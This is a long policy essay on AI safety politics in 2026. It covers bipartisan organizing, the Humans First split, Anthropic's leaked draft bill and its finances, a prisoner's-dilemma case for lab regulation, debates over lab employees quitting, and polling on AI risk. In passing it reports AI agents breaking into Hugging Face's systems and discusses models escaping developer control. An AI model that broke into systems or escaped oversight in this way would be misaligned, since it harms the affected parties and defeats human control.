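Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it was almost certainly never going to pass. Those who refused it may therefore have lost little, and the rise in concern about AI after July suggests that waiting was a reasonable bet. But Leicht fears the refusal will deter the next politician who wants to try an unusual compromise. He wants new donors to fund groups with different views, including some that would accept a deal like Trahan's.

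### Organizing in both parties

The first argument for a cross-party campaign is that Democratic and Republican voters have similar views on AI. In a 2025 Pew survey, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. A poll by the AI Policy Institute found that 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted guardrails on AI. A left-wing campaign gives up the support of many people who already agree with it, at a time when a Republican is president.

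In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, announced a declaration of shared principles that faith groups, conservative media figures, unions and progressive organizations had agreed on in New Orleans (Hardin, 2026). The institute's Ben Cumming told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders on the same side. The newspaper added that the movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears. They could all sign a promise to keep humans in charge, but to write a bill they would have to specify what that means.

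Public First, whose largest known donor is Anthropic, supports each party's candidates separately, so the parties don't have to agree. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, started it in late 2025 with a fundraising goal that Gizmodo's *The Latest Thing AI Is Accelerating Is How Much U.S. Elections Suck* put at $50 million. It works with two super PACs, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Each can use its own party's language in a primary, and a Republican candidate doesn't have to accept help from a group that also praises Democrats. Leading the Future has a similar pair of super PACs.

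The arrangement suits the way super PACs work. Eth explains in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that their advertisements need not persuade anyone about AI, because their real audience is other politicians. This approach requires less from voters than a mass movement does, but it leaves a group with no members to defend it. Public First doesn't have to name all its donors, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes the movement for tolerating secrecy about its own money while demanding openness from AI companies. One donor told Transformer that the main motive was to counteract the industry's spending.

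Brendan and Randan Steinhauser try to persuade conservatives more directly. Brendan helped build the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of 2009, and managed a campaign for Senator John Cornyn of Texas. He now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which lobbies, organizes and tries to get AI risks into the news. Randan, who has worked on campaigns in more than 30 states, leads its Faith Coalition. Both are Catholic. In a fall 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Randan argued that people who believe God made humans in his own image have a moral duty to stand up for humanity. This argument for preventing extinction doesn't mention corporate power, and it may reach churchgoers who would ignore a democratic socialist.

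Shapira worried that Democrats were using AI safety to fight Trump, and said he had publicly declared himself a Republican partly to counter this. Brendan Steinhauser agreed that the movement must not become partisan. He named Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri as Republicans who had understood the danger early, but conceded that Democrats had been quicker to see the politics of it. He also said that a lot of tech money was flowing into the White House and that no amount of it would make Americans trust the industry, both of which a left-wing populist would agree with.

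*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an online post, gives another reason for caution. Its author accepts that regulating the world's richest companies requires getting into politics, but warns against "hobby politics", such as a group's views on immigration or the Middle East, which make it less credible to people who might otherwise support AI rules. Anyone who recruits organizers from the populist left will find it hard to avoid that movement's other causes. Mamdani is famous for several of them, so his name alone could put off some conservatives.

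But a group can use the left's methods without adopting the rest of its program. Humans in Control, Gates's group, trains volunteers to recruit and lead their own teams, which organizers call the snowflake model. It wants AI to be an important issue in the 2028 presidential election, and is concentrating on states that vote early in the primaries, where volunteers can question candidates from both parties. It had planned for volunteers to give presentations in towns across the country on the day the Mamdani campaign manager's essay appeared.

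The organization's director since August has been Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org. The organization tries to prevent drift by training volunteers and being clear about its main goal, an international agreement not to build AI that humans cannot control. It accepts donations from lab employees but not from founders or top executives. It admits that organizing may grow too slowly for 2028, that people angry about today's harms may not care about losing control of AI, and that it still needs a more politically diverse team.

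The founder of Sapiens First, another new group, thinks a populist movement will happen whatever AI safety people do, so mainstream reformers and grassroots activists should shape it together. The slogan is "AI by the people, for the people", which the founder believes either party could support. The founder argues that a broad coalition needs "ideological discomfort" and cites the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who worked with white supremacists against Vladimir Putin. The example is weak support for the argument, since that alliance did not remove Putin.

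### The split at Humans First

Humans First tried to unite left and right in one organization and gave up about a month after its public launch. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, the idea grew out of 2025 talks between Joe Allen, a writer and editor on Bannon's *War Room* show, and the leaders of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Two of the center's staff incorporated the group in January 2026, and the center lent it money. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organize the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, led its conservatives, and Alexander McCoy, a progressive organizer, led its left.

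In April the group announced that Kremer would become its chair. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reported that the group described itself as "grassroots conservatives committed to fighting for an America First AI policy". The announcement also said that progressive staff would "spin out into their own organization", according to The Dossier, a publication that had been attacking the group for weeks.

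Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the bipartisan structure was a great idea in theory, but that left and right use different words and work in completely different ways. She told Transformer that a leader needs the trust of her own people, and that this trust is hard to keep while she is officially tied to people who wanted the other presidential candidate.

Money was probably another reason for the split. The Center for AI Safety had received more than $10.5 million from what is now Coefficient Giving, a funder backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, a major Democratic donor. Critics called Humans First an astroturf operation, and Trump listened to some of them, including investor Marc Andreessen. Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds, concluded that these attacks seemed to have played a significant role in the split.

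If so, Leicht's warning about incubated movements came true within months. garrison wants donors to support both right-wing and left-wing groups, and argues that few groups refuse money just because the donor also funds the other side. He makes a possible exception for donors as famously partisan as George Soros, which is how critics of Humans First saw Moskovitz.

Becoming openly conservative brought some benefits. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in May more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser, signed a letter urging the president to test and approve the most powerful models before release. Humans First organized the letter. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to give the government early access to their models for national security reviews, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*,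 so the signers were asking Trump to make a voluntary practice compulsory. They could ask as loyal supporters, which a joint letter with progressives would not have allowed.

The split didn't end the attacks. In July, Fox News published *The hidden left-wing network powering a 'conservative' rebellion* (Schmad, 2026), which reported that Humans First had enlisted Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists for its protests against data centers. Allen had left because he disliked the split, and McCoy had left too. By late summer the progressive half still had no director.

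The episode is a warning against putting both sides in one organization, especially one funded by a donor whom one side distrusts. It is much weaker evidence against separate groups cooperating on a bill, as Bannon's followers and Democrats did over the ban on state laws. It also doesn't favor the populist left in particular, because Kremer is a populist too. In a Washington Times column shortly before the split, Kremer (2026) told conservatives to let "Big AI billionaires" know that their movement was not for sale, which is close to what Guardrails Alliance tells Democrats.

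Local campaigners seemed to care less about these divisions than the national organizers did. In July, on a day of protest that Humans First had called, more than 30 people marched in Kenilworth, New Jersey, against a planned data center. Some progressives had emailed the local organizer, Renee Spaziani, to say they were uneasy about the group's politics. Spaziani learned about Kremer's part in January 6 from a reporter that day and went ahead with the march.

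## Whether AI companies can be allies

Anthropic funds much of the cross-party campaign. themayadecline expects both Anthropic and OpenAI to become opponents once substantial limits on their power are under discussion, because those limits would cut their profits. But a company in a race also loses money to its rivals, so it may welcome a law that slows everyone down, even if the law costs it money.

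### Why a company might ask for limits

Suppose two AI companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives invented scores for how well each company does, with Company A's score first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Companies A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether or not B races. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B slows down, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if they both slowed down.

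The companies can't easily escape it by themselves. Each would gain by breaking a promise to slow down, and a pact between competitors may also violate antitrust law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) addresses that risk. A law that binds both companies raises each one's score from 2 to 3, so two companies that cared only about profit should both support it.

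Now suppose Congress considers a ban that would leave each company with 1. Each company gets 2 from the race, so both oppose the ban. The essay's inference therefore holds for the strongest measures, including the pause and the ban on superintelligence that its author mentions. It can fail for milder ones, because a company will compare a proposed law with the race it is in, which may be much less profitable than having the market to itself.

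Real companies are not identical, which makes agreement harder. If A has a large lead and gets 3.5 from the race, it will oppose a rule that gives it 3, even if B would gain. The scores also count only business interests. Executives who thought the race might kill them and their families would give racing a much lower score, and might even accept a ban. The essay excludes that possibility by assuming that the labs put profit first.

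Anthropic's position at the end of November fits the simple version of the example well. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. But he also wanted the law to slow development down. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists his five proposals:

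- Companies would assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
- The government, or auditors it approves, would test models and could block the training, internal use or release of one that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees.
- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, and a regulator could extend the wait.
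- Safety and security standards would rise with a model's abilities, and the authorities could stop companies that failed to meet them.

A power to stop a company from training its next model is a substantial limit. Still, as the example predicts, Amodei's proposals stopped short of a pause or ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), which found them more detailed than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who has a bill with Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI, replied that laws were better than blog posts. Casar had a point, because principles put little burden on a company until somebody turns them into a bill, and the bill Anthropic had already drafted was much weaker.

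### The "milquetoast" bill

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing lawmakers a draft federal law on AI safety. This is almost certainly the "milquetoast bill" in the LessWrong essay, which links those words to a post by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who attacked the draft when it leaked. *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* (80,000 Hours, 2026), an episode from 3 November, also attacks the draft. In it, Rob Wiblin discusses the leaked text and Anthropic's defense of it.

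Much of the draft was ordinary safety regulation. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, large developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would review each company regularly and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the companies could pay these evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

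The fight was over who could stop a dangerous model, and how. Under the draft, the government would have to go through several steps:

1. The Commerce Department would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
2. The department would have to explain how and when the harm could happen, and prove that no less restrictive measure would prevent it.
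3. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., would decide the case from scratch, without deferring to the department's judgment.
4. An order to stop would expire after 45 days, and the department would have to prove the whole case again to renew it.

Wiblin was unsure whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would count as "imminent" under these rules. No other federal agency could suspend a model under the bill. States would lose the power to require their own safety disclosures, outside evaluations and incident reports, which would cancel most of the main AI safety laws in California, Illinois and New York. The draft also listed halting a dangerous model among the powers states would lose, but a drafting error left that clause unconnected to the rest, so states would have kept that power under the leaked wording.

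Many of the critics were people Anthropic might have expected to support it. Calvin thought the bill would leave the public less protected against catastrophe than existing law does. In June, Anthropic had published a framework that told Congress not to override state laws without a strong federal replacement. Alex Bores noted that the bill was weaker than that framework, even though AI agents had since broken into Hugging Face's systems. Both reactions appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Hashim (2026) concluded in Transformer's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the company's business interests seemed to have taken priority over safety.

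Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was less critical. He called the bill "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than other frontier labs had. He preferred its rules on auditors' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Trahan and Obernolte had introduced in July. But he thought Anthropic's draft was weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act because it gave regulators almost no power to write new rules and made emergency shutdowns harder. It also didn't require the government to license auditors, so they might compete to offer the labs the cheapest and least demanding inspections.

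Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that congressional offices had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He wrote that the risk threshold came from California law, and that courts needed a meaningful standard to keep governments from abusing their power to halt a model. He pointed out that the draft let a court stop a lab from using a dangerous model internally, as well as from releasing it. He also promised to revise the part on state laws.

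Mowshowitz answered him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He welcomed the rule on internal use as a big improvement, but objected that an incident like the one at Hugging Face would not have reached the threshold. He was also troubled that Anthropic had opened negotiations with a compromise. Lawmakers usually treat a company's proposal as the most it will accept, and further bargaining tends to weaken the proposal.

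The draft supports the essay's prediction but is weaker evidence of Anthropic's motive. Anthropic had a reason besides profit to fear giving the executive branch a quick way to stop its work. The Trump administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, export controls in June forced the company to cut off access to two of its models for nearly three weeks. Bullock and Wiblin both thought this could explain why the company wanted strict limits on the Commerce Department.

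Fear of a hostile president doesn't explain the limits on the states so well. If that was Anthropic's concern, it could have left more power with California or let state attorneys general ask the court to stop a model, as Wiblin suggested. A company might reasonably fear lawsuits from 50 attorneys general, but then it is protecting itself from all regulators, as themayadecline says it would.

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei took a different position. He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in many areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they had followed the rules. Criticism may have changed the company's position, or the position may already have been changing, since Cimino had said in October that Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new for the draft. The next bill Anthropic supports will show how much of this it meant.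 For now, the change gives campaigners reason to keep both criticizing the company and talking to it.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus, the disclosure investors must receive before a public share sale, shows why a long pause would be painful. The company had adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, after a loss of $1.8 billion a year earlier, WGCU reports. Third-quarter revenue was nearly $17 billion, up 47% from the second quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). The company spent about $14 billion on infrastructure and computing power in the first nine months of the year.

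Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the price of the share sale, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the means of overseeing it. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* adds that the company repeatedly told investors it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

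These warnings confirm that the two aims conflict, but they also make it harder for shareholders to complain that nobody told them the company might slow down. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' returns. The essay's claim that Anthropic will now raise profits "through any means necessary" does not account for this duty. The protection is limited, though, because only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose, and they usually have the least reason to do so.

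Amodei's November essay was an early test of how investors would react to a delay in AI development. He announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and might wait longer if its security and safety work was not ready. Anthropic's shares rose about 9% that day, according to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’*. But the essay also described how Anthropic was using Claude to replace software it had bought from other firms, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Investors may have been more excited by this use of Claude than by the delay. At most, the rise suggests that a short delay doesn't frighten them, and it is weak evidence of how they would react to a pause lasting years.

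Some writers on the left suspect that AI companies want to slow down for financial reasons. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money so fast that their finances, more than concern about safety, could explain their calls for a slowdown. Anthropic's later profit figures make this less convincing for Anthropic. But if the suspicion is right, it weakens the LessWrong essay's argument, because companies that cared only about money would be asking for limits. They would make poor long-term allies, since they would want to speed up again as soon as they could afford to.

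### Where the companies have helped

Anthropic has paid for much of the opposition to the AI industry's best-known political network. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, and that Amodei and some of the company's researchers also gave to the group's super PACs. The $40 million was a small sacrifice for Anthropic, which earned that much in about five hours in the third quarter. Anthropic also has its own lobbyists, and Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that it spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

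The money has still helped people Anthropic doesn't control. One of Public First's super PACs supported Bores in his congressional primary, and Bores later became one of the sharpest critics of Anthropic's bill. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, which campaigns to get money out of politics, told The New Republic (*Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*) that ideally none of these PACs would exist. But as long as they do, McGlynn would rather have some of the money on the side of regulation.

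Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which 1,224 lab employees had signed by the time Mowshowitz wrote about it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers asked the US government to help develop the technical and legal means of slowing AI development across all companies. They blamed competitive pressure for the fact that no company or country will slow down alone, which is almost exactly the problem in the two-company example. But they asked only for the option to slow down later. A company can support that without giving up anything now, and can still argue later that it is too soon to slow down.

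Both companies have endorsed a letter, and since September they have also promised to invest more in safety and taken steps to slow their work on advanced models, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*. A lab will sometimes accept a delay that no law requires, then, but these steps are not evidence that either company would let somebody else make that decision. Both have kept releasing more advanced models and say they want to moderate the pace of development without stopping it.

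Anthropic says it is postponing its next model and moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and related work. It is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. That is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, which is unsurprising, since Anthropic's rivals are not waiting at all. A law could make the longer wait feasible by imposing it on every company.

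### Guardrails Alliance and Anthropic's money

Guardrails Alliance, where the essay's author works, has sometimes been on the same side as Anthropic. Guardrails Alliance and Public First's super PAC both supported Bores in the primary, and both groups oppose Leading the Future. That is not enough to show that they coordinated, and Gage's guide puts them in separate factions with different main donors.

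The overlap shows that a group can treat Anthropic as an opponent and still benefit, without a formal partnership, when Anthropic spends money on the same candidate. This is a sensible way to act on the essay's advice, because a campaign that refused to support anyone Anthropic's money had helped would have had to abandon Bores, who wrote one of the country's strongest AI safety laws.

But the overlap complicates the group's message. Guardrails wants voters to punish politicians who accept the AI industry's support, and many voters won't distinguish Anthropic's money from that of the investors behind Leading the Future. An opponent could use the same attack against Bores. Guardrails could answer that it objects to money spent to prevent regulation, but that is harder to explain in a 30-second advertisement than an attack on AI billionaires.

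### Employees are not the company

Lab employees often want something different from what their employers want. Staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI have funded Dream NYC, a political group that Gage lists as an ally of Public First, while OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors to the other side. Anthropic's stock market listing will probably make thousands of its current and former staff millionaires, at least on paper. Leicht expects some of this money to go into AI policy, and writes that most lab employees think the American government has handled AI badly.

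Employees also have power because the companies compete for them. Amodei says he asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. Wiblin wants critics to use the same pressure on Anthropic. He argues that labs fear their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys, so public criticism can change a company's behavior faster than a law can. He ended his attack on the draft bill by asking people inside Anthropic to object to it.

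That influence lasts only while management tolerates it. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in simultaneous, separate meetings. Wiblin says the company gave each of them a different and rather weak reason, then cited a larger breach of trust that it would not describe. The Wall Street Journal later traced the firings to a leak investigation. Whatever the reason, the remaining staff have seen that safety researchers can lose their jobs suddenly.

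Other employees leave by choice. Jacob Coxon's resignation did more than most campaigns to bring AI risk to politicians' attention. Mowshowitz reports that Robert O'Callahan quit Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already moving too fast. These resignations have led some in the movement to ask whether every employee who fears AI should quit, and whether campaigners should tell them to.

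### Whether to tell the labs to stop alone

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued against this in *Against SURA*. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is his name for the view that a company worried about losing control of AI must stop building it even if its rivals continue. On this view, worried employees must also quit even if their company is better than the others, and a worried country must restrict AI even if other countries race ahead.

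Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A. But he thinks it probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of survival therefore depends on Plan C, his name for everything else. In Plan C the race continues, and the best hope is that the leading companies understand the danger and work hard to make their systems safe. That requires worried people inside those companies. If campaigners persuade them to leave, or the most careful company to close, people who worry less will take over the work. In the two-company example, the careful company would score 1 and its rival 4.

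Mowshowitz agrees with much of this. In his reply, he says Alexander's strongest point is that a pause may fail, leaving everyone dependent on Plan C. But he doesn't think every group has to prepare for both outcomes, since some can work on a pause while others work inside the labs. He accepts that a mass departure of careful people could do harm, but expects that moderate pressure to stop would help more than it hurts, even if the race continues. A few resignations draw a lot of attention, while the labs keep most of their safety staff. He also thinks Alexander exaggerates how many people hold the extreme view.

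Mowshowitz and Alexander differ partly over morality. Mowshowitz thinks it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, and he rejects the excuse that somebody else would build it anyway. He accepts that someone might still decide to do it after weighing the consequences, but thinks they should not pretend it is innocent. Alexander compares building AI with using it, since customers also support the companies. Mowshowitz finds the comparison absurd, and he is right that one subscription contributes far less to the danger than a year of research on more powerful models.

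The bigger disagreement is about how much good careful people can do in the labs. Alexander puts the overall chance of catastrophe at about 25%, and thinks a very good version of Plan C would work more than 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told him it was wild to expect one group to solve the problem with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz is less certain than either of them, but sees several routes to a 90% chance of doom. If Alexander is right, influence inside the labs is extremely valuable and campaigners should be careful not to lose it. If the pessimists are right, that influence is worth much less, and a resignation that helps bring about a pause is worth more than another year of safety research.

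The argument over Anthropic's bill gives Alexander some practical support. When the draft leaked, Mowshowitz rushed out his first post without reading the full text, partly so that the company's employees could look into it and ask questions. That could work only if some people at Anthropic cared about the answer. Campaigners can ask such people to oppose their company's lobbying, or to support a law that would slow every lab, without telling them that quitting is the only decent option.

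## Whether jobs, children and data centers belong in the same campaign as extinction risk

Most people who are angry about AI worry about their jobs, their children or a data center planned nearby. themayadecline wants them in the same campaign as people who fear extinction, because laws against any of these harms would cost the same companies money.

In Transformer, Alex McCoy, the progressive organizer who helped start Humans First, made the practical case for a combined campaign. He argued that Congress will eventually pass something about AI, and that the groups with organized supporters will shape it. Fear of extinction has not yet produced many such supporters. A protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. PauseAI's biggest protest up to then, in London the month before, drew about 300. In the same period, more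 than 1,800 people signed a petition against a single data center in a small Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition is much easier than marching, so the comparison exaggerates the data center campaign's advantage, but the project did not go ahead.

McCoy calls jobs, surveillance, children and data centers "symptoms" of a single problem, which is that unaccountable investors and executives are gathering too much power. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and worries mainly about extinction, imagines a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, a data center is going up behind the school, the teenager is always on ChatGPT, and the daughter wants to leave college to work in construction. A campaign could recruit all three now. A campaign that waits until they fear superintelligence may be too late to prevent it.

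The climate movement is the usual precedent. According to another Transformer article, it made a global problem tangible by tying long-term risk to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. This worked partly because taking a gasoline car off the road reduces both the fumes that neighbors breathe and the carbon dioxide that warms the planet. An AI campaign needs everyday demands that also reduce the risk of extinction, and many of the popular ones do not.

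### What the polls measure

Most registered voters in the March NBC News poll thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and Bill McInturff, the Republican pollster who ran it, called the issue "up for grabs" by either party, according to Savage Minds. In David Shor's polling after Jacob Coxon's resignation, 80% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause widespread job loss in the next five to ten years, and 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

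Other polls found similar levels of concern about humanity's survival. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that in Politico's mid-September online survey of 2,064 adults, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together, these groups make up 63% of respondents. In the three-state poll by Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, between 60% and 65% agreed that AI could eventually pose a risk to humanity's survival, according to Common Dreams.

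The pollsters asked different questions, so their results don't independently confirm one number. Shor asked how likely it was that AI *could* pose a threat, Politico asked how big the risk was, and Data for Progress asked whether people agreed that AI could *eventually* pose one. Somebody who put the chance of extinction at 5% might reasonably report a risk in all three polls. The polls show that most Americans don't find the idea absurd, but not that most expect it to happen. Only 48% of Politico's respondents wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risk.

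How much voters care about AI is harder to measure, and the results vary far more. Shor ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters picked their top two issues from a list of 16, and 1% put AI first and 3% put it second. But in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published in October, 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote.

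Pew and Echelon asked different questions, so the gap between their results doesn't mean that AI became eleven times more important to voters between June and October. Pew let people call as many issues "very important" as they liked. The economy got that answer from 84% of people, and AI came 11th of 16 issues. Echelon made people choose between issues, so a voter who cared about ten of them could still name only one as a first choice.

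Polls of voters after the election also seemed to disagree about how much AI mattered. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026), which drew on exit polls of thousands of people, reported that AI data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quoted a different result from Brent Buchanan, whose Republican firm Cygnal also polled voters. He said AI came last among the issues that drove their votes, at 1%. Both findings can be true, because the exit poll asked about data centers and let voters name many major factors. About nine in ten voters also named the cost of living and government corruption as major factors, which put data centers well behind both (CBS News, 2026).

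Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Pew found that 61% of voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centers near them, and only 8% liked them for it. Voters will back action against the AI industry when somebody raises the subject, but few choose a candidate because of it. The best electoral argument for a joint campaign is that the cost of living does decide votes, and electricity bills connect it to AI.

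### What moves people to act

Some critics on the left have long complained that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. In a 2025 paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still troubled them much more.

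That should reassure unions and parents' groups considering an alliance with people from LessWrong. It is a weaker answer to Anton Leicht, who fears that everyday harms will push extinction risk aside. He expects this to happen when allies bargaining over a bill have to give something up, which people reading headlines don't have to do.

People may also worry about a harm without being willing to act on it. In March 2026 Social Change Lab published a randomized trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on harms from AI after reading about them. On the resulting index, environmental damage scored highest at 100, followed by job loss at 58, harm to relationships at 38 and human extinction at 14, the lowest score. The scores are relative, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. The trial also measured actual behavior, and over a quarter of the participants had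 signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

The score for jobs is more surprising than the low score for extinction, because job loss is often the first danger people mention. In a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, the Seismic Foundation found that job loss was their second-biggest worry about AI, after the replacement of human relationships. Existential risk came last in every demographic group, according to Transformer. Job loss may worry people without moving them to act because they have no obvious place to object to it, whereas they can object to a data center at its site or at a planning meeting.

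The British trial is a weak guide to America in late 2026 because the news clearly affected what participants cared about. Anger about child safety surged in their written answers in the week when the scandal over fake nude images made with the chatbot Grok peaked. The trial came out before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and before Coxon resigned, so extinction risk might score better today.

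Both experiments also compared harms, whereas the essay mainly proposes naming a culprit. A voter who is unmoved by the risk of extinction might be furious to learn that a billionaire is taking that risk for money. This is only a guess, but it would be cheap to test, and Guardrails Alliance should test it before spending millions on the message.

### An advertisement and a farmers market

MIRI is trying the opposite approach with a campaign about extinction alone, made with the agency Don't Panic and launched in November 2026. The campaign includes a video intended for cinemas and outdoor advertising planned for New York. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, welcomed the effort but doubted that it would persuade anyone new. The video says superintelligence "threatens everything we love" but never defines the term or explains the threat. Viewers already agree that extinction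 would be bad, but they see no connection between the end of humanity and the bad helpdesk chatbots that, in rcc's view, shape most people's idea of AI.

Another reader, Caleb Biddulph, replied that plenty of people distrust AI companies and have seen *The Terminator*, and that many respond better when emotion comes before argument. Seth Herd thought any advertising was better than none, because its absence suggests that hardly anyone cares. All three were guessing about viewers very unlike themselves, but rcc's objection is the strongest, because the advertisement asks people to oppose a technology that many of them could not describe.

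MIRI's chief executive said the campaign's point is that companies are racing ahead and "the public never agreed to the risks". That is a complaint about power as much as about danger. The congressional candidate in rural Virginia who wrote in The New Republic says almost the same thing, that nobody elected these companies and they should not control humanity's fate. Even a campaign about extinction alone apparently needs some populism.

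The candidate had not meant to raise AI at first, so the account gives some idea of what voters bring up unprompted. Parents asked how to protect their children from addiction and self-harm, and their own aging parents from scams. Teachers wondered which skills were still worth teaching. Several pastors suggested that the devil was at work. At one town hall in Pittsylvania County, a third of the questions were about AI, or more than half including those about data centers.

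A 73-year-old watermelon grower at a farmers market brought up extinction too, moving from the price of fertilizer and diesel to "these rogue bots" that might "just kill us all".

The candidate isn't a neutral witness, having spent time at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center and, they admit, looked for any excuse to talk about AI for years. People who go to town halls also care more about politics than most. But the watermelon grower went from talking about diesel to talking about extinction in one conversation, without a strategist's help. The candidate thinks people who warn about existential risk have made a coalition harder to build, because they often talk about the danger they understand best and leave out the dangers other people live with. That criticism is fair, and acting on it doesn't require anyone to stop talking about extinction.

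### What three popular laws would do to superintelligence

Recruiting more people doesn't help much if they then win the wrong laws. A joint campaign could, for example, win a ban on new data centers, a rule against chatbots in schools and a tax on companies that replace workers with AI.

The data center ban would do the most to slow superintelligence, because frontier labs need enormous computing power to train models, run them and try out new ideas. Local opponents stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 even without a national ban. But existing data centers would keep running, and a lab short of computing power could shift chips from serving customers to training its next model, or find ways to do more with the chips it had. Some construction would move abroad, though days after the midterms President Trump threatened to penalize American companies that build data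 centers overseas, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Local bans would do even less than a national one, because a developer can try the next county.

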